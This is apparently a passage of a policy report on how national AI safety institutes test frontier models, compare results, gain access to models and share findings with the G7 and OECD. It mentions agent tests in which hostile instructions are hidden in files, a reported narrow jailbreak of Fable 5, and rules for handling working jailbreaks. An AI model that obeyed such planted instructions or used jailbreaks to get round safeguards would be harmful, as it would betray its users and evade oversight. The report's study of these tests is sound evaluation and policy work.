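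A third AI model also judged the answers. Its verdicts differed from the human ones on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Most often, they differed because the AI judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one case, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The tested model explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The AI judge accepted this as factual, while the human judge thought it encouraged the user.

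This disagreement is a serious problem for comparisons because it is about as large as the gap between English and the other languages. An institute that relied on the AI judge alone might report that a model's safeguards were equally good in two languages only because the judge had missed more of the failures in one of them.

Human judges don't remove the problem entirely. Canada's institute had the prompts translated into Cantonese for a Hong Kong audience, but assessed the answers by the laws and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some of the prompts written to test malicious use were no longer valid in the Canadian context. Two institutes can therefore understand the same answer correctly and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. More test runs would not settle such a disagreement, because it is about law and custom.

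The figures come from a single run per language. Repeated runs in English and Japanese gave sufficiently consistent results, and Japan and Australia also ran independent tests in Japanese and Mandarin. Vij and colleagues still recommended that future tests use several runs in every language, prompts adapted to each culture, and clearer rules for borderline answers.

### Agents are harder to compare

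In the exercise on agents, Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) described the exercise as the Network's largest so far. In the fraud and leak tests, two models had simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and sending messages. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, the user made a harmless request, but the agent came across a hostile instruction hidden in a file or had to choose between two recipients with the same name.

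Depending on the language, Model A, a larger closed model, passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, and Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed 14% to 35%. These rates are hard to interpret because an agent could fail by doing harm, by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to use the tools. France's institute concluded that testers should report each type of task separately.

The Farsi results show how a combined score can mislead. On the tasks about sensitive information, Model B's pass rate was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. After looking more closely, Canada's team concluded that the model was worse at carrying out the hostile instructions in Farsi, not safer, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. An official who saw only the pass rate might have missed that risk.

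Human judges found agents harder to assess, too. For example, they disagreed on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity. Some readily marked difficult cases "not applicable", while others made themselves choose pass or fail. The exercise's formula still counts "not applicable" cases in the total, so a hesitant judge lowers a model's pass rate. The report also contains two figures for Model A's pass rate in English, 57.1% in the chapter on Farsi and 60% in the one on French.

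One of the two AI judges disagreed with the human judges on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter, so institutes can't correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount. An AI judge may also have affected a ranking when South Korea's institute compared smaller and larger versions of the same models. The larger versions usually passed more tasks, but in the fraud tests one did worse than its smaller version, and the testers thought mislabelling by the AI judge was a possible cause.

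The cybersecurity strand came closest to a controlled experiment on comparability. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two other models, E and F, on two benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). They began with shared settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded on 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but 10.5% on Cybench, and Model F succeeded on 56.5% of attempts on Intercode but 8.2% on Cybench. Both benchmarks consist of "capture the flag" tasks, so two institutes testing Model E could truthfully publish scores for "cyber capability" that differ by more than 50 points.

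Changes to the prompt or the tools had no significant effect overall. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents often ran Python from the command line instead. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperature settings, while Model F's changed little. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models, but its detailed analysis consistently identifies Model E as the one sensitive to temperature.) Using the same temperature for both models would therefore look fair but put one at a disadvantage. Seah and colleagues suggest a quick trial to find good settings for each model before the full test.

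Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The British test of Claude Mythos Preview showed that this doesn't hold for stronger models, and Seah and colleagues had warned that a low limit could understate what such models can do. Members who want to compare models over several years will have to raise the limit from time to time and rerun some old models at the new limit so that the results stay comparable.

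More attempts reduced the uncertainty, but only up to about five. The invented Model Y is also plausible, because Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. So for about half of the Intercode tasks, the result depends on whether an institute reports the average success rate or counts a task as solved after at least one success.

Some failures had nothing to do with the models' abilities. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. One task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. If several institutes copy a faulty task, they will get matching results that are all wrong. Matching results are therefore good evidence that institutes followed the same procedure, but weaker evidence that the results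 are correct.

The US institute helped run the pilot but is not listed as a participant in either later exercise. However, the testers used its version of Cybench in the cyber tests.

### What the Network has agreed on method

The members turned some of these lessons into general principles after their San Diego meeting. In the statement they published in February 2026, relayed by the AI Security Institute, they agreed that evaluators should:

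- state what a test is for before they run it;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, at least in principle;
- give uncertainty estimates and check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately, with headline findings that non-specialists can follow;
- consider different languages and cultures.

They also had not settled whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Other open questions were what to test first with limited resources, how much to disclose, how to test whole systems, and how flexible a template for reports should be. A template would help officials because they could compare two reports much more easily if both gave the token limit and the scoring rule in the same place.

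The first detailed guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came at the Seoul meeting in July. It covers tests that a computer scores without a person judging each answer. It is for third-party evaluators, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says include organisations that assess models for governments. The members wrote it as advice, with no penalty for ignoring it.

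Under the guidance on objectives, evaluators should decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, then check that the chosen benchmark measures it. For example, a high score on written biology questions is more direct evidence of knowledge than of laboratory skill. Evaluators should also record what the test leaves out, avoid benchmarks that are too easy or too hard to distinguish between the models, and watch for benchmarks whose answers a model may have seen in training.

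The most useful advice on comparability separates scoring from the way a model produces its answers. Evaluators should always score the models they compare by the same criteria and with the same graders. Prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. This is sensible, but two institutes can follow the guidance, use different prompts and get different scores. Readers therefore need to know whether a test measured models under equal conditions or each at its best.

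For elicitation, the Network recommends dividing the test questions into three separate sets. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, use 70 to 80% of the total to improve their prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported score. Without this split, they could tune the prompts to the questions they report on and exaggerate the model's ability. However, the split makes the final test smaller, leaving only 8 to 12 of the 40 tasks in Cybench, for example. Even with 25 questions and a true success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that large benchmarks need a smaller share for tuning.

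The Network advises evaluators to begin with small trial runs and to save the full logs of the tested model and any AI judge. They should also record the exact model version, the version of the test code and the company that hosted the model. The host matters because providers may compress a model or limit the length of its inputs, which can materially change its capabilities. The Network suggests comparing early results with published scores to catch such changes. It also wants evaluators to check AI judges against human judges on a representative sample, as evaluators did in the exercises.

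### The American draft behind the guidance

The Network based its guidance on existing work, above all the US draft NIST AI 800-2. NIST presented the draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as a preliminary, voluntary set of practices and invited comments until the end of March. The draft has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance covers the first two but not the interpretation of results. It refers readers to the draft for more detail and adds specific advice for third-party evaluators, especially on elicitation.

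NIST (2026) acknowledged the American influence, writing that the consensus from San Diego reflected many of its centre's own efforts, including this draft. This influence benefits the other members because the US government is less likely to dismiss a foreign result if the testers used a method that its own experts helped to design. But NIST can revise its document without the other members' consent, and they would then have to decide whether to adopt the changes.

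Even with a common procedure, institutes can differ on how certain a result is. In another publication, AI 800-3, NIST applied a family of statistical models to results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases the statistical models measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The Network asks evaluators to report uncertainty but lets them choose between standard errors, confidence intervals and credible intervals. Two institutes with identical scores could therefore publish different margins of error, and only one of them might call a difference between AI models meaningful.

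A larger limitation is that the guidance does not cover tests of agents, safeguards or tendencies, or studies of how much a model helps people, although the Network notes that many of the practices also apply to agents. The findings that have worried governments most, such as the simulated 32-step network attack and the universal jailbreaks, came from tests of these kinds. The members have begun where agreement is easiest. After Seoul they planned to give particular attention to agents, according to the AI Security Institute.

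### Testing the product instead of the model

People usually use an AI model as part of a system, such as a chatbot with access to a company's documents, filters on its answers and tools for taking action. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains how the system changes the risk. A model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay out the wrong refund.

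Singapore's institute recommends that evaluators access the system as its users do, reproduce its tools and memory, and keep the test away from live services. They should examine how the system reached its result as well as the result itself. The right measure depends on the system's design. For an agent with a fixed workflow, evaluators can check whether it took the steps in the right order. That check would be unfair for an agent that chooses its own steps, so they should check the outcome instead, such as whether it updated a file correctly.

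The institute advises evaluators to name failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and otherwise to compare the system with its earlier versions, with people or with similar products. It doesn't propose a universal pass mark. It acknowledges that results are difficult to compare between deployments because they depend heavily on context, and it calls for shared reporting standards.

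Testers therefore face a trade-off between realism and comparability. A realistic test of a Singaporean bank's chatbot is useful to the bank and its regulator, but is little help in judging a Canadian hospital's chatbot, even if both use the same model. Countries can exchange results on models more easily than results on systems, which are mostly useful for local decisions.

### Shared methods, separate judgements

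The Network's members now share much of a method for automated tests of models, but they have not agreed on thresholds. Neither the February statement nor the July guidance sets a score at which a model is too dangerous to release or its safeguards are too weak. Neither text obliges a member to accept another's results in place of its own tests.

Governments would have to agree on a scoring rule before they could set a common threshold. If they agreed to act whenever a model solved 60% of the invented tasks, Model Y would reach the threshold if testers counted a task as solved after one success in ten attempts, but neither model would if testers used the average. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as harm, which is easier for a cyberattack than for an answer about copyright or privacy.

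The EU has gone a little further in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Network notes that the code requires evaluations to be reproducible and backed by evidence that they measure what they are meant to, including under real conditions. But one government can still find a reproducible result alarming while another finds it tolerable.

Governments can use each other's results for some decisions. If a British test shows that an attack is possible, French officials can rely on it to warn companies. But they should not rank two models on figures from different institutes unless the institutes used the same tasks, budget and scoring rule.

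Institutes could compare more results if they shared full logs. An institute that receives another's logs can apply its own scoring rule and judges without running the model again. In the invented example, the company and the security official could each get the number they need from the same 200 attempts. The Network already advises evaluators to keep such logs, but in February its members could not yet agree on what evaluators should share.

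## What can an institute get to see, and what may it pass on?

Institutes can share logs and scores only for models they have tested. Britain's AISI has had some of the best access of any government body, but in September 2026 the White House asked two leading American developers to withhold new models from it. AISI had no legal right to those models and could only negotiate.

### Access by agreement

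In April 2024, Hemmadi reported in *U.S., U.K. AI Safety Institutes to jointly develop tests* (2024) that the British government had obtained voluntary promises of access from eight developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. By April 2026, AISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

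The American agreements show what such a deal can cover. On 5 May 2026 the US centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. A model with full safeguards refuses many dangerous requests, so testers who see only that version can't easily tell whether it lacks an ability or is refusing to use it.

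Without an agreement, an institute can test a model that is on general sale, as any customer could. It would have to test with the safeguards in place, and it would find any weakness too late for the developer to fix it before release. If a developer offers a model only to selected partners, an institute outside that group can't test it.

Institutes also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing requires privacy for both sides and that current methods protect evaluators especially poorly. When an institute tests a model through an API, its questions pass through computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. If the developer kept the questions and trained on them, its next model could score higher without being more capable. A good agreement also limits what the developer may do with the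 institute's questions.

Companies can end these arrangements or make exceptions to them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to demand a model and that only new legislation could change that. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee listed the lack of such powers among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit a model's release. AISI would supply technical evidence.

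Separating the two jobs might help AISI stay on good terms with developers, since the regulator would be the one compelling them to share information. Legal powers also have limits, because officials can only demand information they know exists. A company that cooperates willingly may tell testers about a problem they would not have thought to ask about.

### The June order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept the review of new models voluntary. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the president promised not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the order allows the government up to 30 days with a model, that an earlier draft allowed up to 90, and that some industry officials wanted 14. Alston & Bird's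 *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* emphasises that the order also ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, however, the Commerce Department used export-control law to impose a licensing requirement on Anthropic.

Accounts of the department's action differ, partly because the department did not publish its letter to the company. The best evidence of the action's form and scope comes from Anthropic's statement and from journalists who saw the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 June. He told the company to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos or Fable models to any country or any "foreign person", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. A US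 official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. It did not set a general rule for AI developers or order Anthropic to shut the models down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described it as a directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter had that effect until the government granted a licence. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Its other models remained available.

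The reasons for the restrictions are less certain than their scope. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Bloomberg, which saw the same letter, wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right if he named the kind of risk the law covers but offered no evidence that these models posed it.

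Anthropic believed that officials had acted because of a jailbreak for Fable 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traced the information to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it to the government. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) noted another explanation, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That account rested on one source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

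The order came three days after Fable 5's public release, and both governments had helped test the model. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release. If so, a later report of a narrow bypass outweighed months of work by the company and weeks of official testing.

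The testers may have made no mistake, since a model can resist universal jailbreaks and still have narrow weaknesses. The problem was that no rule had been agreed on which weaknesses justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic argued that the standard applied to Fable would stop all new releases by all leading developers. The company has an interest in this argument, but AISI's record of finding universal jailbreaks supports part of it.

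The legal basis was also new. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it had no such power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

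If remote use by a foreigner counts as an export, the US government could require a licence for each American model that a foreign institute such as AISI wants to test through an API. The wording Bloomberg quoted makes no exception for allied governments' testers.

### Who counts as a trusted partner

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, another Reuters report, says they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models. The partners would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. The leaders pledged closer coordination on AI in a joint statement, but Reuters described the scheme only as under discussion.

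In another letter to Anthropic on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This exemption was separate from the similarly named international scheme from Evian. It covered listed organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company said the government had approved the model for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not include a similar exemption for Fable 5. The department lifted its restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

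In late June two White House offices used a less formal way to limit access, asking OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

The government later extended this approach to the lists of organisations that get restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies need approval for their lists under a programme called Gold Eagle, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relays a CNBC report. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. After the June order, a company had good reason to expect consequences if it refused.

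A place on such a list might not be enough for an institute to do its job. A bank needs a working model to find flaws in its own software, but testers may also need a version without safeguards, a large computing budget and contact with the developer's engineers. The published accounts of these schemes describe partners that use models for defence and contain little about institutes that evaluate them. If G7 governments want the Evian idea to help their institutes, they will have to ask for testing access explicitly.

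### Britain's early access in doubt

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials told the Financial Times they saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

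AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons committee, in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". The company had therefore not singled out Britain. De Zoete added that AISI spoke to Anthropic and other companies daily and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The letter does not establish why access was restricted, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

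On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard. On 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

American officials wanted to be sure that the systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to CNA. A senior official told Politico that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Bloomberg, however, called the request a change of policy. The official's claim fits AISI's earlier tests of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra only if American reviewers had finished with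 those models first.

The American position is defensible. Each additional organisation with access to an unreleased model makes a leak more likely, and a government may want to know what a model can do before foreigners use it. But the delay could leave British testers little time if the US review takes the full 30 days and the developer wants to release its model soon afterwards. They might then not find a weakness the Americans had missed until after the release, when the public could exploit it.

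The British government did not criticise the request publicly. It said AISI worked closely with the United States, and that the risks "do not stop at national borders". Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Reuters relayed the story in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), and the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day, AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports.

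Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Reports of the September request mentioned two other companies, so this example does not show that AISI had received the models the White House wanted to hold back. Narayan also did not say in his announcement whether AISI had ever received Mythos 5.1.

Narayan attributed the result to talks with the US government and the developers, including at the United Nations and at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported. But he was confident that AISI could test the newest models.

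### Who does the reviewing in Washington

Several American bodies share the work, and outsiders can't fully see how they divide it. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, made the September request, according to Politico's sources. In June, it and the White House's science office had approached OpenAI. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also joined a meeting about Anthropic's models at the Commerce Department, which issues export licences.

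The Commerce Department also has the technical testers, at CAISSI. Intelligence agencies may take part as well. Before Trump signed the June order, Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* reported a plan to give them and other agencies a role in reviewing advanced models. The press reports of the September request mention only "US authorities", so they do not show which agency was testing the models.

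On 4 August officials met technology leaders to finalise the review process. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the review would apply only to closed models, which their developers control tightly, and that it was unclear whether the White House would publish the details. Foreign institutes don't know how long the review will take or what a model must do to pass, so they can't plan around it. Open-weight models cause less difficulty because any institute can download them once they are released.

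A British law giving a regulator the power to demand models would solve only part of the problem. A developer could no longer refuse just because testing was inconvenient, but if the US government prohibited the transfer, the developer would have to break one country's law to obey the other's. Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and an American company is unlikely to risk those to satisfy a British regulator. The EU could face the same conflict when it uses its power to demand access.

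### What can go to whom

Once an institute has tested a model, it has to decide what to tell other governments. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes rules for what the two institutes should give the other members of the Network. In July 2026, Canada's institute argued more broadly for openness in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry ministry (ISED). The table combines the advice from both papers with the different roles of the Network and the OECD.

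| Information | One close ally | The Network | The OECD | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except some test questions and elicitation techniques |
| Summary results | Yes, before release if the developer agrees | Yes, after release | Yes, after release | Yes, after release |
| Full results | Yes, under the terms of access | After release, with controls on dangerous content | Seldom useful | Selected extracts |
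| Dangerous details | If the ally needs them | Only vetted members with a need | No | No |
| Commercial secrets | Only with the developer's consent | No | No | No |

Newer institutes gain most from shared methods, because they don't have to build their tests from scratch. Independent evaluators and several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The OECD can also use shared methods when it writes definitions or compares national policies. But Thurnherr warns that if every institute adopts the same approach, they may all repeat the same mistake. She adds that institutes may find it harder to change a strategy after sharing it widely.

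If evaluators published every test question, future models could learn the answers in training. Canada's institute therefore suggests withholding a large part of each test set, though it acknowledges that evaluators still disagree about how much. The Network's members could keep the withheld questions and use them to check whether a high score on the published questions reflects real ability.

Ministries and businesses are the main readers of summary results, such as a success rate with its margin of error. After AISI published its April results for Claude Mythos Preview, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. The results showed them what the model could do without explaining how to repeat the simulated attack. A summary can still mislead if it leaves out the test's limits, and a poor score can damage a company's relations with the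 institute.

A model's test scores may be sensitive before its release and harmless afterwards, because competitors can learn from them early what the developer has achieved. Early results are therefore better shared with a single ally than with the whole Network. Britain and the United States prepared for such exchanges in April 2024 by signing a memorandum that allowed their institutes to share staff and information.

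Full results include the score for every task and the logs of every attempt. They are useful to an institute that wants to check or rescore a test, but the OECD would rarely need them. The logs of a biology test may contain answers that could help someone make a weapon. For such data, Canada's institute recommends that evaluators describe how they built and checked the test and, where possible, provide invented examples in place of the dangerous ones.

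Working jailbreaks, attack code and hazardous test questions are most useful to people who can fix the weaknesses they expose, usually the developer. A government agency that defends power stations may also need details of an attack, but a minister deciding whether to issue a warning does not. Dangerous details would serve little purpose in OECD reports, which are meant for many governments and often for the public.

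Commercial secrets include a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its training data and the methods used to make it. Competitors would gain most from a leak, and companies might then show the institutes less. But a secret can contain evidence that governments need. In October 2026 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted parts of the report and refused to give the Commons committee the full version, because publication could help other developers work faster.

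In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted the commercial reason for not publishing the material and asked for a confidential copy instead. His letter of 4 December gave the company a week to reply. He argued that the committee had to judge the risks to the country and that confidentiality would protect the company. This argument is strong for a small group of readers with a clear duty, but it would be much weaker for a network of ten governments.

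### Where the two proposals disagree

Under Thurnherr's proposal, institutes should share useful information with the Network by default, unless it could contain a company's sensitive information or a leak could help someone to build more capable AI or harm national security. They should keep information that poses any of these risks from the Network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases one at a time.

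In Thurnherr's scheme, the institutes should share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of AI incidents by default. They should not normally share results for unreleased models with the Network. Most other test results, even for models already on the market, fall into a "gray area", as do detailed evaluation methods and forecasts of what future models will be able to do. Thurnherr says that these categories are too broad and that later work should divide them further.

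Canada's institute asks all evaluators, including companies, to be open by default and to justify what they withhold. It says they should always explain the purpose and method of a test, the model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. It then distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need every detail of a weakness to repair it.

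*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, divides the results of biological safety tests into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those not to be shared externally. It recommends sharing information with a wider group only if there is high confidence that this won't spread dangerous knowledge or draw attention to a dangerous idea. This default is more cautious than that of Canada's institute, which expects evaluators to justify withholding information rather than publishing it.

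In the case of AISI's April test of Mythos Preview, Canada's default works better than the British-American proposal. Thurnherr's rules would have required a separate decision about the results, because the test could have revealed something about a company's unreleased technology. Canada's default would have favoured publishing the results, with dangerous details removed, once Anthropic had announced the model. AISI did publish, and other governments learned of a threat they could prepare for. It also published results for a newer version of the model the next month, so publishing the first results did not end its access.

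Thurnherr and Canada's institute disagree more clearly about jailbreaks. Thurnherr's rules would keep a working jailbreak from the Network because a leak could harm national security. Canada's institute would let evaluators send it securely to the developer or to government bodies, such as the Network's members. The June dispute over Fable 5 shows why the developer should get the details. Anthropic said it had only verbal evidence of the bypass, which made it harder to test the claim or repair the model.

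The case for sending a jailbreak to all ten members is weaker. Most of them can't repair the model, and each additional recipient increases the risk that the method could leak. They can act on a brief notice that describes the weakness, its likely consequences and whether the developer has fixed it. An institute that wants to check the repair, perhaps in another language, has a better reason to ask for the method itself. Canada's institute already recommends careful vetting and a legitimate need to know for access to hazardous datasets. If evaluators applied the same conditions to jailbreaks, most of the disagreement would disappear.

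The proposals also protect against different losses. The Canadian paper concentrates on misuse and on test questions that become useless once published. It gives little guidance on trade secrets or on whether an institute may share results before release. Thurnherr covers both and is the better guide on them. If AISI had sent early scores for American models to nine other governments without permission, US officials would have had a stronger reason to stop its access in September.

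Thurnherr assumed that Britain and the United States both had direct access to leading companies, and asked what they should give other countries. Britain learned in 2026 that its access can depend on Washington, even when the developer is willing, which weakens that assumption. AISI therefore has reason to share cautiously, but also to invest in partners who could test models with it. In April Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as countries Britain wanted to work with on AI security.

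AISI and the developers could settle many of these questions before a test begins. For example, an access agreement could allow AISI to send summary results to the Network on the day of release and require it to give any jailbreaks to the developer at once. It could also let AISI urgently warn an ally if a test revealed an immediate danger. The developer would then know what might become public if it cooperated, and other governments would know when to expect the results.

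## How do institutes' findings reach the G7 and the OECD?

An institute has no seat of its own at the G7 or the OECD, so even with permission to share a result, it needs someone else to take it there. The table below lists a step as documented if an official text or public statement shows it, and as inferred if the only evidence is who works with whom.

| Route | Who carries the finding | Form | What the forum can do with it | Evidence |
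|---|---|---|---|---|
| National ministry | The minister or the leader's sherpa | Briefing, usually confidential | Agree on wording; create a working group | Reporting lines documented; briefings for G7 talks inferred |
| The Network | Officials from its members | Shared methods; accounts of how each country assesses risk | Compare national approaches | Invitation documented; no public record of a meeting |
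| Cybersecurity agencies | Agency officials in G7 groups | Threat assessments; technical advice | Exchange warnings; agree on good practice | Groups' role documented; use of institutes' results inferred |
| OECD expert groups | Institute specialists | Comments on drafts; methods; data | Publish a report; revise a definition | Groups documented; institutes' effect on texts inferred |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Independent scientists | Summary of published research | Start from a common body of evidence | Contents public; effect on G7 and OECD texts inferred |

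Officials can also read what an institute publishes. But test reports rarely contain wording that a negotiator can use, so someone has to turn the results into a proposal.

### Through a minister

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose minister, Liz Kendall, attended the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026. *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that she held separate talks there with Japan's representative. AISI had published its first test of Claude Mythos Preview only weeks earlier, in April. What AISI told Kendall before the meeting is not public, so it is plausible but unproven that the result shaped the British position.

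A finding from Japan's institute has to pass from one ministry to another, because the institute sits under the economy ministry, while the internal affairs ministry represented Japan in Paris and at an online meeting in October. The institute already connects many ministries, which should help. Germany and Italy have no national institute in the Network to brief their ministers.

Findings also lose detail on their way to the G7. In their Paris declaration, the ministers recognised that AI systems may have design flaws and security weaknesses. They added that malicious actors may misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Institutes test for several of these dangers, but the ministers cited no test, model or threshold. An official reading the declaration can't tell whether the dangers have grown since the previous year or at what point a government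 should act.

Such vagueness is normal in a text that seven governments must accept. The wording gives officials a reason to work on a risk, but to decide what to do about it they need the underlying result, which the institute has to send them separately.

### From Montréal to Paris

Less than six months before the Paris meeting, the G7 had produced a very different text. In Montréal on 9 December 2025, its industry, digital and technology ministers wrote about AI mainly as a source of growth. They wanted smaller companies to adopt it and workers to learn to use it. They accepted that people needed more trust in AI systems, but did not describe how someone might use an advanced model in an attack. They mentioned neither the institutes nor the Network, whose members met in San Diego that month.

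The ministers announced a "G7 AI Network" of the officials who lead the use of AI in the public sector. It is easily mistaken for the institutes' group, but its work does not involve testing frontier models. The officials held workshops on common problems and began a catalogue of software that governments can share.

In Paris, secure AI was the first of the ministers' four priorities. They also promised to "initiate discussions" with various stakeholders, including members of the Network and the OECD, which is the G7's most direct offer to the institutes in these texts. The discussions would aim at "improving mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks", promoting innovation and encouraging the adoption of AI.

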